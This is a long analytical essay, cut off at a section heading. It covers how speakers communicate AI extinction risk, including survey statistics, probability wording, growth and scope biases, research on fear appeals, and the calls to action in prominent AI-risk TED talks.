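Speakers can easily drop the condition attached to a risk estimate. Rob Wiblin, introducing Christiano's lectures, says the risk is perhaps as high as 50% without significant additional precautions. By the end of the same paragraph he talks about driving the risk "down from 50%", which sounds like an estimate of the current risk.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, wrote on X that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his own view, not the company's, and that he rated the risk from current models as low. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives his estimate correctly in the body, but its summary attributes the estimate to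 Anthropic's "AI safety researchers" and changes the period to "this decade", which ends about six years before his deadline. The summary probably combined Hubinger's probability with a deadline from Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic that week and said, without giving a probability, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Low estimates can also depend on unstated conditions. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suggests that some optimists must be assuming that governments will ban or restrict the technology. If so, it makes no sense to cite their low numbers as a reason not to restrict it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience at a talk and dealt with this problem by telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed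 largely unimpeded.

Speakers sometimes imply a probability without giving a number, and a listener could easily miss it. Christiano also told his Toronto audience that, for most of them, an AI accident was the most likely cause of death. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada, so his claim implies that an AI accident is more likely to kill them than cancer is. This is a bolder claim than the coin flip because it is unconditional.

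### One survey, several headlines

Many speakers prefer to quote researchers' estimates rather than give their own. The most common source is AI Impacts, which has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Kestin and Soares report that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

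Suppose five researchers put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total divided by five, 16%, and most of that comes from the 62% answer. So one newspaper can report that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5%, another can report that researchers put it at 16% on average, and both are right. A third could report the finding by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that 47% of the people who got this question put the chance at 10% or more.

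The surveyors asked other researchers slightly different questions. One covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. Because AI could also cause either in other ways, the answers should have been lower, but they were slightly higher, with 51% of respondents giving a probability of at least 10%. The gap may be chance, since it is small and different people answered each question. But it fits the suspicion that many respondents made up a number on the spot.

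AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. For the general question, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. A speaker could say that researchers' estimates had doubled, going by the median, or had risen by about two percentage points, going by the mean. The second is closer to what happened. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. That share was 47% in 2023 and 51% in the new survey, across three wordings of the question.

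The survey's respondents may not be representative of AI researchers. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for bias in who replied and found that most groups had replied at similar rates. This is reassuring, but people worried about AI may still have been more likely to reply. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on.

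Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects, as Grace and colleagues warn. They cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. The study's question left out disempowerment and stopped at 2100, which may partly explain why both figures are lower than the 5% in the 2023 survey. But the two groups answered the same question and still differed by a factor of about eight.

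It is also unclear how seriously the respondents take their own numbers. Portfolio cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. Portfolio describes the two results as compatible, since people can accept an extreme risk and still worry more about everyday problems. That may be right, but someone who took a 10% chance of extinction literally would surely mention it more often.

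The spread of answers is more informative than either average. Hanania reports that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, half answered 10% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, and that outsiders therefore can't defer to it as they would to a consensus. A speaker can say all this in about 15 seconds.

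Audiences mostly hear estimates from the high end of that range. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of large AI laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a figure he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade says the sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed mostly had something to say.

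### Words, ranges and trust

Some speakers avoid numbers. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". One listener may take "meaningful risk" to mean 2% and another 40%.

Climate scientists have tried to solve this problem by giving words fixed meanings. In the 2007 reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" meant one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested whether readers understood the words this way by giving 223 volunteers sentences from the reports. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the panel's table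 of meanings, and others saw a numerical range printed next to each phrase. Readers took "very likely" to mean well below 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well above 10%, and their interpretations varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Printing the range beside the phrase helped. A larger study by Budescu and colleagues in 2014, with samples from 24 countries and 17 languages, again found that readers interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended.

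A speaker on AI who calls a 3% risk "very unlikely" will therefore probably leave the audience more worried than intended, and one who calls a 95% risk "very likely" will probably leave it less worried than intended. "Meaningful" is worse than either term, since no table defines it.

Speakers may fear that giving a range makes them look uninformed. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in all. People read short news-style texts, on subjects such as immigration and climate change, that gave a figure alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that it was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figures and their source only slightly less, and the loss came mostly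 from the verbal warnings. A summary on the AI Impacts blog concludes that giving the public numerical uncertainty "is fine", and adds that people should be less confident in an uncertain number.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants. Giving a range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it had no effect on how people judged the source. Older studies were less encouraging. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

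These results carry over to AI only in part. The ranges in the two large studies were for measured quantities, such as migration or infections, and more data could narrow them. "Between 1% and 25%" for an AI catastrophe is the middle half of a set of opinions. The truth could lie outside that range, whose top is 25 times its bottom, and asking another thousand researchers wouldn't narrow it. The advice to say the number next to the word and to be open about the range probably still holds, but trust may not hold up as well when the range amounts to an admission that nobody knows.

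### What follows from not knowing

Some people do hear "nobody knows" as good news. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander uses the term *safe uncertainty fallacy* for reasoning from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He is criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, that extinction by AI is a distant possibility like every other future, and that society should therefore go ahead.

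Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. No one would know what was going to happen, and that uncertainty wouldn't be comforting. Listing a hundred possible outcomes, only one of which is that the aliens kill everyone, wouldn't make the chance of that outcome 1%, because the outcomes needn't be equally likely.

Cowen's argument is better if he means that past inventions are a guide. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, so perhaps the next one won't. But then he is making a forecast after all, and others can make a different one from different cases. Alexander instead lists human ancestors that gave rise to a more intelligent species, which in his telling wiped out its predecessor every time. The chance of extinction is near 0% based on the first list and near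 100% based on the second. Alexander calls trading such lists "reference class tennis". The list of inventions also could never include one that ended the species, because nobody would be left to compile it.

The reverse fallacy goes from "nobody can show that this is safe" to "this will probably kill us". It is just as bad, and speakers who warn about AI are more tempted by it. Yudkowsky is right that there is no agreed plan for things to go well, but he needs his other premises to conclude that disaster is nearly certain. Alexander comes close to a milder form of the same mistake when he says that a completely uncertain statement should get a probability of 50%. By that rule, extinction gets half if the only other outcome is survival, but it gets a third if survival is split into "AI helps people flourish" and "little changes" and all three outcomes are treated alike. He objects to the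 same trick with lists of outcomes in the starship case. However, his own estimate of 33% doesn't rely on the rule, since he says he reached it by thinking about the question at length.

Uncertainty does support taking precautions whose burden is small compared with the possible loss. Another reader of Hanania argues that policy should be very similar whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, because either is far too high. That seems right for outside audits or incident reporting. It's less obvious for a halt lasting decades, which would also delay any benefits from AI, so the difference between 2% and 17% could matter a lot.

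### Dates

In his 2015 TED talk, Bostrom said that experts had been asked when there would be a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, and that their median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group. He added that it could come much later or sooner. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the source of these figures, also reported a 90% chance by 2075.

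That date has held up so far. Portfolio gives the 50% date in each AI Impacts survey as 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the survey published in 2026. The newest median falls inside Bostrom's range, although AI Impacts used a different definition, asking about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Individual forecasts vary much more than these medians. In a small survey in October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

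The wording of the question can move the forecast date by decades. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do all occupations, rather than all tasks. In the latest survey, their 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for all tasks, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues also found in 2023 that the format of the question had a large effect. Researchers who had to name the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who had to give a probability for each year on a list put it 34 years away. A speaker could truthfully cite either result as coming from a survey of leading researchers.

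A distant date makes it easy to put the problem off. Harris addressed this in his TED talk with an analogy he credited to Russell, that if aliens sent a message saying they would arrive in 50 years, nobody would wait 49 years before preparing. A near date avoids that problem but can soon be proved wrong. Suppose a speaker gives a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and a sceptic gives 5%. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the speaker had given that outcome a 50% chance and the sceptic 95%, so it favours the sceptic's forecast by about two to one. This should make the speaker somewhat less credible, but it is far from a refutation.

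Most viewers won't do that sum, and they'll probably remember only that the year came and nothing happened. Christiano told his audience that there was meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months, but that much of the three-year risk came later. Someone who watches a short clip in 2028 may hear only the first claim and conclude that he was wrong. People can also turn vague remarks into specific dates. A table in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives Geoffrey Hinton's prediction for artificial general intelligence as 2028–2030 and lists the source as "Various statements".

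Changing a date is different from missing one, and forecasters should do it when the evidence changes. The changes have gone in both directions. Grace and colleagues report that, of 18 specific tasks AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and 2023, researchers moved 15 later and only three earlier, even though the date for machines matching humans at everything moved earlier. A speaker can answer the charge of crying wolf fairly well by giving the old date, the new one and the reason for the change.

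### Why fast growth sounds slow

People disagree over dates partly because they imagine growth differently. Suppose an AI system can now complete tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of task it can complete doubles every four months. After one year, or three doublings, it could handle eight-hour tasks. After three years, or nine doublings, it could handle tasks of 512 hours, which is about 13 working weeks.

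Someone who assumes linear growth sees a gain of seven hours in the first year, adds another seven for each of the next two, and arrives at 22 hours, which is less than three working days.

| | Doubling every four months | First year's gain repeated | Doubling every eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| After 1 year | 8 hours | 8 hours | about 3 hours |
| After 2 years | 64 hours | 15 hours | 8 hours |
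| After 3 years | 512 hours | 22 hours | about 23 hours |

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, which psychologists call *exponential growth bias*. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponentially growing series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to continue the pattern by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Special instructions about exponential growth didn't improve the answers. So a speaker who says "AI is improving exponentially" probably hasn't conveyed much, and would do better to work through the multiplication year by year.

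The last column of the table shows that if the doubling time is eight months instead of four, the three-year figure is about 23 hours, almost exactly what the straight-line thinker guessed. So a speaker who measures progress over a fast year and assumes the pace will last two more years can be about as wrong as a listener who doesn't understand doubling. Progress might slow because of shortages of chips, power, data or money, or it might speed up if AI takes over more of the research, and we can't tell which from the arithmetic.

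### Why large losses sound alike

People also show *scope insensitivity*, meaning that their concern hardly grows with the number of victims. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Some of this may be reasonable, since the researchers also told people that 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population. Still, the results suggest that a speaker can't expect an audience to feel the difference between a million deaths and a billion.

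The same problem makes small probabilities sound harmless. A 1% chance that AI kills all of roughly eight billion people amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths, close to the toll of the Second World War. The comparison helps because listeners already know the war was terrible. It shouldn't be the whole argument, because with a large enough loss even an absurdly small probability would give an alarming result, and the 1% is still somebody's judgement.

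Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how people think about extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was by far the greater, because extinction also prevents all future generations. The study had 2,507 participants, who were members of the British and American public and British students.

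Most people wanted to prevent extinction, but in the basic version fewer than a quarter agreed with Parfit that it was uniquely bad. They seemed to be thinking mainly of the people who would die. The share who thought extinction uniquely bad was nearly half when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. It was about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and roughly three-quarters when they told people that humanity would otherwise have a very good future.

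People can disagree with Parfit without making a mistake. Ignoring 198,000 birds is hard to defend, but a person can reasonably care more about living people than about people who might one day exist. The result means that a speaker who says "extinction" gets across the deaths but mostly not the lost future. If the argument depends on that future, the speaker has to describe it. Tegmark came closest to doing this at TED when he asked his audience where they wanted the technology to take them.

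## Fear, hope and what the audience is asked to do

Early in his 2016 TED talk on AI, Harris says that most people "seem unable to marshal an appropriate emotional response to the dangers that lie ..." (quoted in Davey), and that he has the same problem. He tells his audience that none of them would be enjoying the talk if he had convinced them a global famine was coming, but that death by science fiction is fun to think about.

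He is probably right that people's feelings lag behind their stated beliefs. The Americans in the AI Impacts poll started out with an average risk estimate of 24%, and someone who felt that number the way people feel a bad diagnosis would struggle to think about anything else. It's less clear what response would be "appropriate". Experiments can show whether fear persuades people, but not whether they ought to be afraid or how much, because that depends on how large the risk is, which nobody knows. A talk could therefore leave people too frightened as easily as too calm.

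### From fear to action, or to avoidance

Researchers call a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them a *fear appeal*. Anti-smoking adverts are the usual example. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published a theory of why some fear appeals work and others fail, the *extended parallel process model*. Allen and Witte (2004), in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, describe how a listener responds, roughly in this order:

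1. The listener judges the threat: how bad it would be, and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial or improbable, they ignore the message.
2. If it seems serious and personal, they become afraid, and want to do something about the fear.
3. They then judge the response on offer: whether it would work, and whether they could carry it out.
4. If they think both, they try to control the danger, usually by doing what the message recommends.
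5. If they doubt either, they try to control the fear instead. They may deny that the danger applies to them, avoid thinking about it, or decide that the speaker is manipulating them.

The third step is about *efficacy*, the audience's belief that a proposed response would work and that they can help bring it about. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung may ring a helpline or just turn the page, but someone who hears a talk about superintelligence has no helpline to ring. When a message doesn't mention a response, people judge efficacy from past experience and existing beliefs, and no listener has experience of preventing an AI takeover.

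Harris complains about the first two steps, since his audience hears about a threat and enjoys it. A speaker who fixes that problem but offers no response runs into the third step. In Witte's model, threat and efficacy multiply each other, so if the audience sees no efficacy at all, more fear should produce only more avoidance, not more action.

### What experiments on fear have found

In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), the original of the French article, Witte and Mike Allen combined the results of more than a hundred articles. Stronger fear appeals were slightly more persuasive than weaker ones. The strength of the appeal had a correlation of 0.14 with attitudes, 0.11 with intentions and 0.15 with behaviour, so it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how people behaved.

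Stronger appeals also produced more denial, avoidance and irritation, with a correlation of 0.20. Both effects can occur in one audience because people react differently, and those who reacted defensively were less likely to take the advice.

Witte and Allen found no significant interaction between threat and efficacy, so their results did not support the multiplication, which matters most for AI talks. To their surprise, frightening messages with a weak remedy persuaded people more than mild messages with a weak remedy. Witte and Allen point out that few studies varied both threat and efficacy, so the test may have been too weak to find an interaction. Their practical advice, that strong fear appeals work only with an equally strong remedy, goes further than their results.

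Fifteen years later, a larger review, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), collected 248 samples with 27,372 people in total. On average, the more frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen the more frightening message would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time. Witte and Allen had found an effect of almost exactly the same size.

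Tannenbaum and colleagues tested two versions of the claim about efficacy: that a fear appeal without a remedy will backfire, and that it will only work less well. They found support only for the weaker version. An efficacy statement can still make a large difference. In one anti-smoking study from their database (Wong and Cappella, 2009), fear had no effect on people's intentions without an efficacy statement (−0.01) and a large effect with one (0.81).

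Fear also worked better when the message asked for a single act, such as getting vaccinated, than when it asked for a lasting habit. Stressing the listener's personal risk affected both what people intended to do and what they did. Christiano's remark about his audience's most likely cause of death stresses personal risk in this way. "Humanity could go extinct" includes the listener too, but is much easier to hear as a statement about other people.

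Tannenbaum and colleagues found no general type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals backfire, although some appeals backfired badly in individual studies. The worst result in their table comes from 52 smokers in a 1966 study by Leventhal and Watts. The more frightening message made smokers much less likely to get a chest X-ray, perhaps because they didn't want to know the result.

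*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes an ongoing dispute between researchers who think fear generally helps and those who think it triggers defensive reactions and helps only in very rare cases. The University of Waterloo's *5c. Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts Tannenbaum's review with a 2013 meta-analysis in which threat and efficacy each worked only when the other was high, as Witte's model predicts. The meta-analysis, by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, covered only six studies, but it was limited to experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behavior. Many of the studies in Tannenbaum's larger review measured only attitudes or intentions.

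People often don't act on their intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that people were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine after seeing a frightening flipchart than after a plain one.

A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it regardless of what other people do, but writing to a politician about AI protects the writer only if many others do the same, the politician acts, and the resulting law works, probably in several countries at once. Almost none of the health research studies requests like this, so it would be rash to expect an effect of 0.29 from a TED talk.

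### The comparison with climate change

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI risk than smoking is, because one person can't solve it either. In *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole used interviews, focus groups and similar methods to study how people in Britain reacted to images of climate change. Frightening images caught people's attention and made the problem seem important. But they also tended to leave people feeling that they personally could do nothing, and some people used the images as a reason to stop thinking about the problem. Images closer to everyday life conveyed the scale of the problem less well, but people found them easier to act on.

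This fits Witte's model well, but the study was small and relied on people's own accounts of their reactions. It also dealt mostly with personal engagement, such as changing how one lives, which isn't what speakers on AI want from their audiences.

Research on activists suggests the opposite. *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow* (Uysal, 2024) lists perceptions of an existential and irreversible climate threat among the main drivers of climate activism, although activists may have become more alarmed by spending time with other activists. The two findings don't really conflict, because members of a movement already have people to act with, unlike someone who sees a terrifying image alone at home. Uysal's study also looks at group identity and efficacy for that reason. If this explanation is right, what a frightened viewer does next depends a lot on whether there is a group nearby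 to join.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) takes the more pessimistic view for AI. It argues that good policy requires a civil society movement, and that talking to people directly about the most severe risks won't build one. This claim is about mobilising people, which is harder than worrying them. Experiments on AI messages have mostly tested only whether the messages worry people.

### Fear and hope in articles about AI

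The most direct test of emotional tone comes from a master's dissertation at Oxford by Johanna Roniger. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans either to a control group or to read one of three articles. All the articles explained that AI is advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses them or because they get out of control. The fear article dealt only with the risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article started with fear and moved to hope. Afterwards, participants reported which emotions they felt and answered questions about risk and policy.

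| | What Roniger asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | How high is the risk from AI, from 1 to 7? | Fear raised it most, then mixed, then hope |
| Regulation | Should a federal agency regulate AI, as the FDA does drugs? | All three raised support, with no significant differences between them |
| Pause | Should some AI development stop for six months? | Fear raised support most |
| Engagement | Will you look for more information or talk to someone about it? | Fear and hope both raised intentions slightly |

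The fear article mostly changed the most extreme answers. Compared with the control group, it cut the share of people who called the existential risk extremely low by two thirds and raised the share who called it extremely high from 2% to 9%. Readers also found it less credible than the other articles, which weakened its effect. Some may have been defending themselves against bad news, as Witte's model predicts, but they may also have reasonably doubted the article because it was one-sided.

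The most useful result for speakers concerns support for regulation, which was highest on average for the hope article, though the difference could be due to chance. People who felt more fear also supported regulation more, so hope itself did not explain the article's result. Roniger's analysis suggests that the hope article made up for its lack of fear by being more believable and by convincing readers that regulation would be effective. If so, an article could gain support through either the threat or the remedy.

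Support for a pause, by contrast, was higher among people who felt more fearful and lower among those who felt more hopeful. This makes sense, because someone who has just read that researchers are making good progress has less reason to want them to stop. So whether adding hope to a talk helps depends on what the speaker wants people to support.

The main weakness is that Roniger tested only one article for each tone. She wrote all three herself to keep them comparable, but she acknowledges that they differed in more than tone. The hope article, for example, described what people are doing to reduce the risk, which could have changed readers' minds without making them feel hopeful. To separate tone from content, she would have needed several articles of each kind. Her account of the mechanisms is weaker still, because she didn't assign people to feel fear or to believe that regulation works.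 People who already disliked AI may have been more likely both to feel afraid and to want a pause. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and asks readers to interpret the results cautiously.

Still, 1,200 people is a decent sample, and the articles ranked roughly as expected on perceived risk. All three increased support for regulation, which is also reassuring for speakers who worry about getting the tone exactly right.

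Speakers can make people feel something through the stories they tell as well as through their tone. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, UK and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about identifiable individuals increased it more than stories about numbers of victims, apparently because people found them more vivid. This finding is difficult to use in a talk about extinction, where everyone is a victim. The story Bengio told at TED about his son may be the closest a speaker can come to using it.

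### Do extinction messages fail because they remind people of death?

One explanation for Harris's complaint is that people can't bear to think about extinction because it makes them think about dying. The most developed version of this idea is *terror management theory*, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon based on the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker in the 1980s. They argue that people, unlike other animals, know they will die, and that they control the resulting terror by belonging to something that will outlast them, such as a religion or a nation, and by feeling that they live up to its standards.

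According to the theory, people defend themselves against a reminder of death in two ways. At first, they push the thought away or find reasons why it doesn't apply to them. Later, once they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they become more attached to their beliefs and to whatever gives them self-esteem. An extinction message should be particularly threatening on this view, because people who hope to live on through their children or their country hear that those will go too.

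The evidence for this appealing explanation is poor. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions, using the 89 studies in their collection whose messages mentioned death. The theory predicts that mentioning death makes a message more effective when the recommended behaviour is good for self-esteem, such as dieting, and less effective when people would have to give up something that makes them feel attractive, such as tanning. It also predicts that mentioning death works better after a delay, when the first wave of defences has passed. The results supported none of these predictions. The test was somewhat crude, because the researchers counted a message as mentioning death only if it used the word, and someone reading about lung cancer will probably think of death anyway.

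A large replication has also cast doubt on the theory's basic experiments. In a well-known 1994 study, Greenberg and colleagues asked American students to write about either their own death or watching television, and then to judge one essay that praised the United States and one that criticised it. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred the author who praised their country. Many Labs 4, published in 2022, repeated the study in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and couldn't reproduce the effect, even in laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers. Pyszczynski and two colleagues replied that the project had departed from its own plan by including samples that were too small, and that the effect appeared when they left those out. They may be right about the plan, but an effect that depends on which samples are included isn't robust enough to explain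 why millions of people are unmoved by a TED talk.

The experiments on AI messages also give little sign of mass rejection. Roniger's fear article raised perceived risk the most, when it should have raised it the least if thoughts of death made people dismiss the message. Alexander's readers were still more worried a month after reading his essays. These results are averages, and some people may well have rejected the message. But the lack of alarm has simpler explanations. People may find the story implausible, think the danger is a long way off, or see nothing they could do about it.

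### What the talks ask for

In *Rage against the machine*, Schwarz and Unselt (2024) examined easily accessible YouTube videos about AI from 2018, when public attention to the subject had temporarily peaked. They sorted the videos by how much threat to society and how much efficacy they presented, and found four frames: high threat, high efficacy, a balance of the two, and no threat. The balanced and no-threat frames were the most common, and videos with these frames mostly told positive or neutral stories about AI. Schwarz and Unselt conclude that the videos they examined didn't deal adequately with either the risks or what society should do about them.

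A typical viewer in 2018 was therefore more likely to come across a cheerful video than a frightening one. The study examined the videos' content and did not measure what viewers took from them. It also predates ChatGPT, and the mix of videos has very probably changed since. But it suggests that "balanced" can be a misleading label, because a video can mention both risks and solutions without covering either in enough detail.

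Speakers who warn about AI in TED talks rarely have trouble presenting a threat, but they differ a lot in what they ask the audience to do at the end.

Harris spends most of the talk trying to make people afraid, then admits he has no solution apart from recommending that more people think about the problem. He calls for something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race and build AI in line with human interests. He ends, as Davey quotes him, by saying that we are building "some sort of god" and that now would be a good time to make sure it's one we can live with. Listeners can think about AI and mention it to a friend, which readers of Roniger's articles said they were more likely to do. But thinking about the problem doesn't reduce the risk, and Harris doesn't say whom to ask for the Manhattan Project.

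Russell ends with his three principles and the hope that, as machines learn what people want, people will learn to be better too. Listeners hear that a response might work, which is one half of efficacy, but not how they could help, because only engineers can redesign AI. Some may leave more relaxed than Russell would like, since people who hear that an expert has a plan may feel less need to press for anything else.

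Yudkowsky asks for an international ban on the largest AI training runs. He wants governments to track sales of AI chips, monitor every data centre and be willing to risk war with a country that refuses to cooperate. Ordinary people can demand a ban from their governments, so in one sense he gives a lay audience more to do than Russell, who calls for new design principles. But he then says he doesn't expect a ban to happen and expects everyone to die.

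According to Witte's model, that is about the worst way to end a talk, because it combines the greatest possible threat with almost no efficacy. But Yudkowsky said it because he believed it, and he would have been wrong to invent hope to get a better response. He could have distinguished "this probably won't happen" from "nothing you do will make a difference", which listeners easily confuse. A listener who accepts his view of the stakes has a good reason to support a ban even if it has only a small chance of success.

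Bengio describes his safer, non-agentic design, asks for help with the project and asks listeners to make sure that everyone understands the risks. He says that most discussions of AI risk focus on fear and that he is betting on love, especially love for our children. Like Roniger's mixed article, his talk presents the danger first and the remedy second. It is also the only one of the four talks that plainly asks listeners to join in. But "join me" is still vague, because he doesn't tell ordinary listeners where to write, what to sign or which law to support.

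TED's format explains some of this. A talk that names a bill becomes dated within months, and viewers in a hundred countries have different parliaments. But a speaker could still ask viewers to put one specific question to their own representative, such as who inspects the most powerful AI systems before companies use them. Fear appeals work best for single acts like this, and most adults in a democracy can do it.

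Public pressure on politicians over AI might work. In 80,000 Hours (2026), *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, a podcast interview with a written summary, Sun describes visiting Washington in February and March 2026. Between her trips, she says, policymakers went from dismissing AI models as "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that only imitate language, to scrambling for a response because their constituents were worried. She also says that far more politicians are looking for ideas about AI than there are good ideas available. This is one journalist's impression, but if she is right, a speaker can now honestly tell an audience that politicians are listening, which would have been hard to justify in 2016.

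### What alarm may cost

People who object to alarming talks worry about what fear might do besides persuade. Allen and Witte note that researchers have found fear appeals can also cause sadness, anger, helplessness and low mood, which a speaker will miss by counting only changed minds. They add that nobody knows exactly how these emotions affect persuasion.

One worry is that people who hear that everyone is going to die will see no point in acting. There is very little evidence on how often people react to AI talks this way. Nate Soares told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. This hasn't made him passive, as he runs an organisation that tries to prevent the catastrophe, but he isn't typical, because his job lets him act on his fear every day. Roniger's fear article didn't make people more passive either, judging by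 what they said they intended to do, but it was much less bleak than Yudkowsky's talk.

Distress is better documented for climate change. Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, more than 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives, and over half agreed that humanity was doomed. Those who thought their government was failing to respond tended to be more distressed. The survey shows that many people can live with a belief in doom for years and that it weighs on them, which someone speaking about AI at a school should probably keep in mind. It doesn't show that frightening messages caused the distress, since young people can also see the floods and fires for themselves.

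The most serious worry is violence. 80,000 Hours reports that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's Sam Altman, and that someone opened fire on the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. According to the summary of the interview, the wider backlash has more to do with distrust of concentrated corporate power than with technical concerns. The summary doesn't blame people who say that AI companies might kill everyone, or suggest that either attacker had been listening to talks about extinction. Alarm has also come from AI companies themselves, which Sun says spent years stressing the risks, partly to attract talented staff and investors.

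When Chris Anderson raised the possibility of violence on stage in 2023, Yudkowsky replied that he had never proposed that individuals use it, and that the decisive argument against it was that it wouldn't work. The force he had in mind would come from states enforcing an international agreement. A frightened person watching a short clip could easily miss this important distinction.

Sun's own explanation is that people protest against data centres and boo at graduation ceremonies because they feel they have no other way to act on their anger. When factories brought in machines in the 20th century, she says, unions could negotiate for the workers. But most office workers today have no union, and hardly anyone knows somebody at an AI company or in AI policy. She doesn't think protesting and booing are the best ways to make AI safer.

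## Future catastrophe or present harm as the main message

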